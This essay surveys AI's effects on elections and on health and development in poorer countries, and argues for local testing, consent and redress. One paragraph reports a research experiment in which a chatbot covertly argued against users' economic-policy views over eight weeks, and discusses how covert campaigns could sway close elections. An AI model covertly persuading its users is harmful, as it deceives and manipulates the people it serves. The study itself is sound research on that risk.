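Before the American elections of November 2026, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the website.

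The test did not measure how many people missed the chance to vote, or how often users would have found wrong information elsewhere. But a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, and many users will not think to check it.

Persuasion could affect elections even when every answer is accurate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

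Many people fear secret manipulation by chatbots, but it may be less effective than open persuasion, and simply requiring chatbots to reveal their purpose may not protect people much. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. However, people have to agree to an open conversation, while a covert campaign could reach every user of a popular chatbot. If only one user in 21 had the open conversation, the average effect across all users would be the same as that of the covert campaign, and a shift of one percentage point is enough to decide a close election.

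### The same chatbot in a city and a village

Whether a flawed system helps depends on what people would have without it. Suppose 100 people are seriously ill and a health chatbot recognises the illness in 70 of them. In a rich city where doctors would recognise it in 90, replacing the doctors with the chatbot means missing 20 more people. In a village without a doctor, perhaps only 30 would seek care in time. If everyone whose illness the chatbot recognises can get treatment, it helps 40 more people.

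But many villagers may be unable to reach a hospital or pay for medicine. If only half of the 70 get treatment, the total is 35, just five more than without the chatbot. If a fault lowers the number recognised from 70 to 60, only 30 people get treatment, the same number as without it.

The fault may also last longer in the village. A city hospital with good records might notice it within a month, and a patient there can ask another doctor or hire a lawyer. If nobody in the village notices it for three years, it will harm 36 times as many people, assuming both places treat the same number of patients each month. In the American voting test, a nonprofit checked the answers, a national broadcaster reported the errors, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot. A wrong answer about voter registration in Malawi might not get that attention.

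People in poor places can therefore have the most to gain from a flawed system and the least protection from its faults. A clinic can reduce this conflict by adding AI to the care people already get, as Penda did, so that patients still have a clinical officer if the system fails.

### Skipping stages of development

Optimists hope that AI will let poorer countries skip stages of development, as many African countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere. A nurse with a good AI system might do much of a doctor's work, so a country could provide better care without waiting decades to train enough doctors.

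Sceptics reply that AI depends on things that poor countries lack. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a basic internet-enabled device costs the region's poorest fifth about a month's income. AI also helps most with office work, whereas about 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture. And people often lack something other than information. For example, a patient whose tumour is recognised by a phone may still have no access to chemotherapy. In a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, access to an AI adviser had no detectable effect on average business performance.

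Poor countries also do not own the leading models, so much of the profit goes abroad. If AI eventually does office work without human help, a foreign company may have no reason to employ people in Nairobi to do it.

The trials so far give the sceptics some support. In Kano, the AI feedback did little to bring health workers' decisions closer to a doctor's. Abaluck and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved patients' health. But the sceptics' case is mainly about economic growth. A baby whose heart defect is found benefits even if Kenya's economy grows no faster. At four cents a visit, even a small improvement in health could be worth the price.

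### Whether fear of extinction crowds out fairness

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the dramatic danger of human extinction diverts attention from the fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. They point out that many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, who profit from AI and have an interest in shaping the rules. They also criticise longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, because it can justify neglecting people who are poor today.

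Their complaint about who takes part in the debate is well supported. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from African or South American countries. Rules written without these countries may overlook problems that are obvious there, such as a diagnostic tool designed as if every clinic had a laboratory.

It is less clear that concern about extinction causes the neglect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. The experiments didn't measure how governments and charities divide their money, which matters more to a clinic in Kano. Poor countries could also be neglected for much older reasons.

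The charge of self-interest does not fit the many people who fear extinction and have nothing to sell. Jecker and colleagues themselves conclude that society should take extinction seriously alongside other urgent concerns. In practice, the two concerns need not compete much. The trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone used models far less capable than the best of 2026, so a government could hold back a model that helps people make pathogens without taking anything away from these patients and pupils. Independent testing and public reports of failures would help with both kinds of harm.

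### What fair use would require

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a joint $50 million investment to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty nonprofit. The following month, the foundation and two partners committed $60 million to research on whether such tools work. The research money is welcome, but a funder and a supplier had announced a large programme months before the best evidence, the randomised results from Penda, was available. The people who will use the clinics should have a say in such decisions, through their own government and in the clinics themselves.

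Patients need to know that a clinic is using AI and roughly how often the AI is wrong. In the Penda trial, patients had to give written consent, and 322 of the 10,913 who were eligible declined. Outside a trial, patients may never find out that AI is being used, because only the clinician sees the tool. A short explanation in the patient's own language would be enough for a system that checks notes, but a system that makes decisions by itself would need more.

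Someone also has to test the system where people will use it. The developers of one app for diagnosing skin conditions reported about 70% accuracy on their own data, mostly from people with light skin. When researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five suggestions only 17% of the time. It never recognised fungal infections, the most common problem in the group. A good local test would also have somebody examine the patients, as the Kano researchers did, since reading the notes alone would have given them too favourable a result. Schools should check whether the weakest pupils are learning, because the average can rise even when they are not.

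People can realistically refuse AI only if they have an alternative. A patient who declines AI should still be able to see the clinical officer, and a pupil should still have a teacher and a textbook. Keeping these alternatives costs money, and a ministry that adopts AI to save on salaries will be tempted to cut them. It could instead use some of the savings to fund them.

Finally, injured people need a way to complain to someone who is required to respond. Since a villager cannot be expected to sue a company in California, the clinic or ministry that chose the system could compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the supplier under their contract. It would also need to record what the system advised and what the clinician did, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the software, the clinician or the illness caused the harm.
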